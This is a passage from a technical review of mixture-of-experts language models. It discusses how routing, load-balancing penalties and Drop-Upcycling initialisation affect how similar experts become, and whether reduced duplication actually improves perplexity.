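SimBal needed about 36% fewer tokens to reach the other method's final loss. Its loss was lower by 0.029 nats in the medium model and 0.025 nats in the large one, more than ten times the advantage of DO-loss over global balancing.

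The similarity scores are harder to interpret because a low average can hide duplication. A score of 0.0255 could mean that all outputs share a small component with 2.55% of their squared length. But the score would be similar if the 32 experts were 16 pairs of exact copies, with different pairs orthogonal to each other. Only 16 of the 496 possible pairs would then match, giving a score of 0.032. The distribution of cosines over pairs would distinguish these two cases.

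The penalty on router vectors used by He and colleagues resembles SimBal's but gave no improvement. Unlike SimBal's, it ignores the vectors' lengths, so an expert with a long router vector can get the highest scores for many tokens even if its vector is orthogonal to all the others. SimBal's penalty on length may explain why all its experts stayed in use.

### How routing shapes the experts

A change to the router can alter the experts because both learn from the same tokens. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive the connection from the gradients. When the router sends a token with hidden state $x$ to expert $i$, the gradients for the router vector $r_i$ and for any gate or up row $w$ in that expert are

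$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,x,\qquad \nabla_w\mathcal{L}=\delta\,x,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both updates lie along $x$. Over training, the router vector and the expert's input rows become different weighted sums of the same hidden states.

Ahrac and colleagues found signs of this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. The higher an expert's router score for a token, the more strongly its gate and up rows responded. In OLMoE, they also removed the router vector's direction from the inputs of the selected experts, one layer at a time, without changing the routing. In 15 of 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as when they removed a typical control direction. The experts therefore use the same information that the router uses to select them.

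This explains how two experts that receive the same tokens could learn the same features, but they don't have to, because the weights in the sums can differ in size and sign. For example, after both experts receive two tokens with equally long hidden states $x_1$ and $x_2$, a row in one expert may have moved along $x_1+x_2$ and a row in the other along $x_1-x_2$. These directions are orthogonal.

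The usual balancing penalty disturbs the connection because it gives every router vector a gradient along $x$, including the vectors of unselected experts. To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models with 64 routed experts per layer on about 50 billion tokens. One used the balancing penalty and a penalty on large router scores, and the other used loss-free balancing.

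| | With balancing penalty | Loss-free |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of router vectors, first MoE layer | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mean cosine of router vectors, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Mean cosine of router vectors, last layer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity on C4 web text | 20.54 | 20.40 |

They conclude that the penalty makes router vectors nearly three times as similar and leaves the softmax less information for distinguishing between experts. But as their explanation suggests, the increase could come from a component that all router vectors share. Such a component raises every expert's score equally, so it doesn't affect routing. A fairer comparison would subtract the average router vector before measuring similarity.

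These cosines also don't measure how similar the experts are. Loss-free balancing gave the more distinct router vectors here but the most similar experts in He and colleagues' models. The models differ in size and design, so the two findings may not conflict, but they are a reason not to use one measure as a proxy for the other.

Ahrac and colleagues also trained a model whose router had no learned weights. The model kept a running average of the hidden states each expert had received and sent each new token to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with a bias to even out the load. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for the learned loss-free router, and the gap was concentrated on rare tokens. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a record of which tokens each expert has already processed. If so, an early split of the tokens could reinforce itself and keep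 the experts different from one another.

### Starting from copies

Upcycling lets developers directly control how much experts duplicate one another at the start of training. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) copies a dense model's feed-forward network into eight experts, then replaces the weights of a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of the neurons in each expert. It draws the new weights at random with the same average and spread as the old ones, and chooses different neurons for each expert.

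The probability that a given neuron survives in both of any two experts is $(1-r)^2$. With $r=0.5$, two experts start with a quarter of their neurons in common, in the same positions, so their flattened weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.25. About 96% of the dense network's neurons survive in at least two of the eight experts.

The table compares starting points for models built from dense networks with 152 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are averages over 12 Japanese and English tests after 500 billion tokens of MoE training.

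| Starting point | Neurons shared by two experts | Score, 8 × 152M | Score, 8 × 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model random | None | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | All | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | All, approximately | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Half of the neurons replaced | 25% | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All neurons replaced | None | 18.9 | 38.9 |

Exact copies did worse than any of the altered versions, and their loss fell most slowly during training. Even discarding all the copied experts was better than keeping them identical. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that duplication can limit a model's performance.

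The experts' routing supports this reading. When Nakamura and colleagues balanced the load over the whole model rather than within each layer, the router always selected two of the plain copies and rarely or never used most of the others. Balancing each layer separately brought the idle experts into use but did not significantly change the loss, as one would expect if the extra experts were still doing much the same work. With half the neurons replaced, different experts came to favour Japanese, English or code under either balancing rule.

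Yet the model with no shared neurons was not the best. Replacing neurons reduces duplication but also destroys knowledge from the dense model, so the best fraction has to balance the two. Nakamura and colleagues tested six fractions for 150 billion tokens, and a fraction of 0.5 did best in the long run at both sizes. An experiment could separate these effects by replacing the same half of the neurons with the same random weights in every expert, which would remove as much knowledge but leave the experts identical.

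The comparison with training from scratch is less informative about experts. The models in the first and last rows of the table both started with random experts, but the upcycled model was 4.4 points better at the larger size. Most of its advantage must come from the attention layers and token embeddings it inherited from a dense model trained on a trillion tokens.

Nakamura and colleagues did not measure similarity after training, so it is unclear how many of the initial duplicates survived. They also note that the developers of Qwen2's MoE model may have used a similar method. That model's experts, which earlier sections treated as upcycled, may therefore have started out less alike than plain copies.

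### Whether lower similarity improved the models

Apart from upcycling, the best evidence for a causal effect comes from SimBal, where similarity fell sharply and perplexity clearly improved. But Omi and colleagues also trained the medium model with loss-free balancing and no orthogonality penalty. Its perplexity was 13.708, 94% of the way from the balancing penalty's 14.086 to SimBal's 13.685. With a different function for the gate values, loss-free balancing reached 13.618, better than SimBal. Adding the balancing penalty back raised perplexity to about 14.0 or more with either gate function.

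Most of SimBal's gain could thus come from dropping a penalty that interferes with prediction. Omi and colleagues do not give PES for the loss-free models, so lower similarity remains a possible cause if those models' experts are as dissimilar as SimBal's. The CKA scores from He and colleagues make that doubtful, because models trained with loss-free balancing had the most similar experts in their comparison and still predicted about as well as models trained with the balancing penalty.

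Changes during training also fit poorly with a simple causal link. Under the balancing penalty, PES rose for most of the run while the model kept improving, so training can add similarity and useful knowledge at the same time.

Most plausibly, routing affects both how well a model predicts and how similar its experts' outputs are. A router that sends tokens to experts more consistently gives each expert a clearer task, which may improve prediction and make outputs less alike. Lower similarity would then mostly accompany better prediction rather than cause it. The evidence that duplication itself does harm is reasonable only for upcycled models, whose experts start as exact copies.

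Researchers could test the effect of duplication directly by adding it instead of trying to remove it. They could train several models from scratch with the same router design and balancing rule, each with a different fixed share of every expert's neurons tied to neurons in another expert, say 0%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The rise in loss at each share would measure how much duplicated neurons hurt performance and give a scale for judging the similarity scores of ordinary models.
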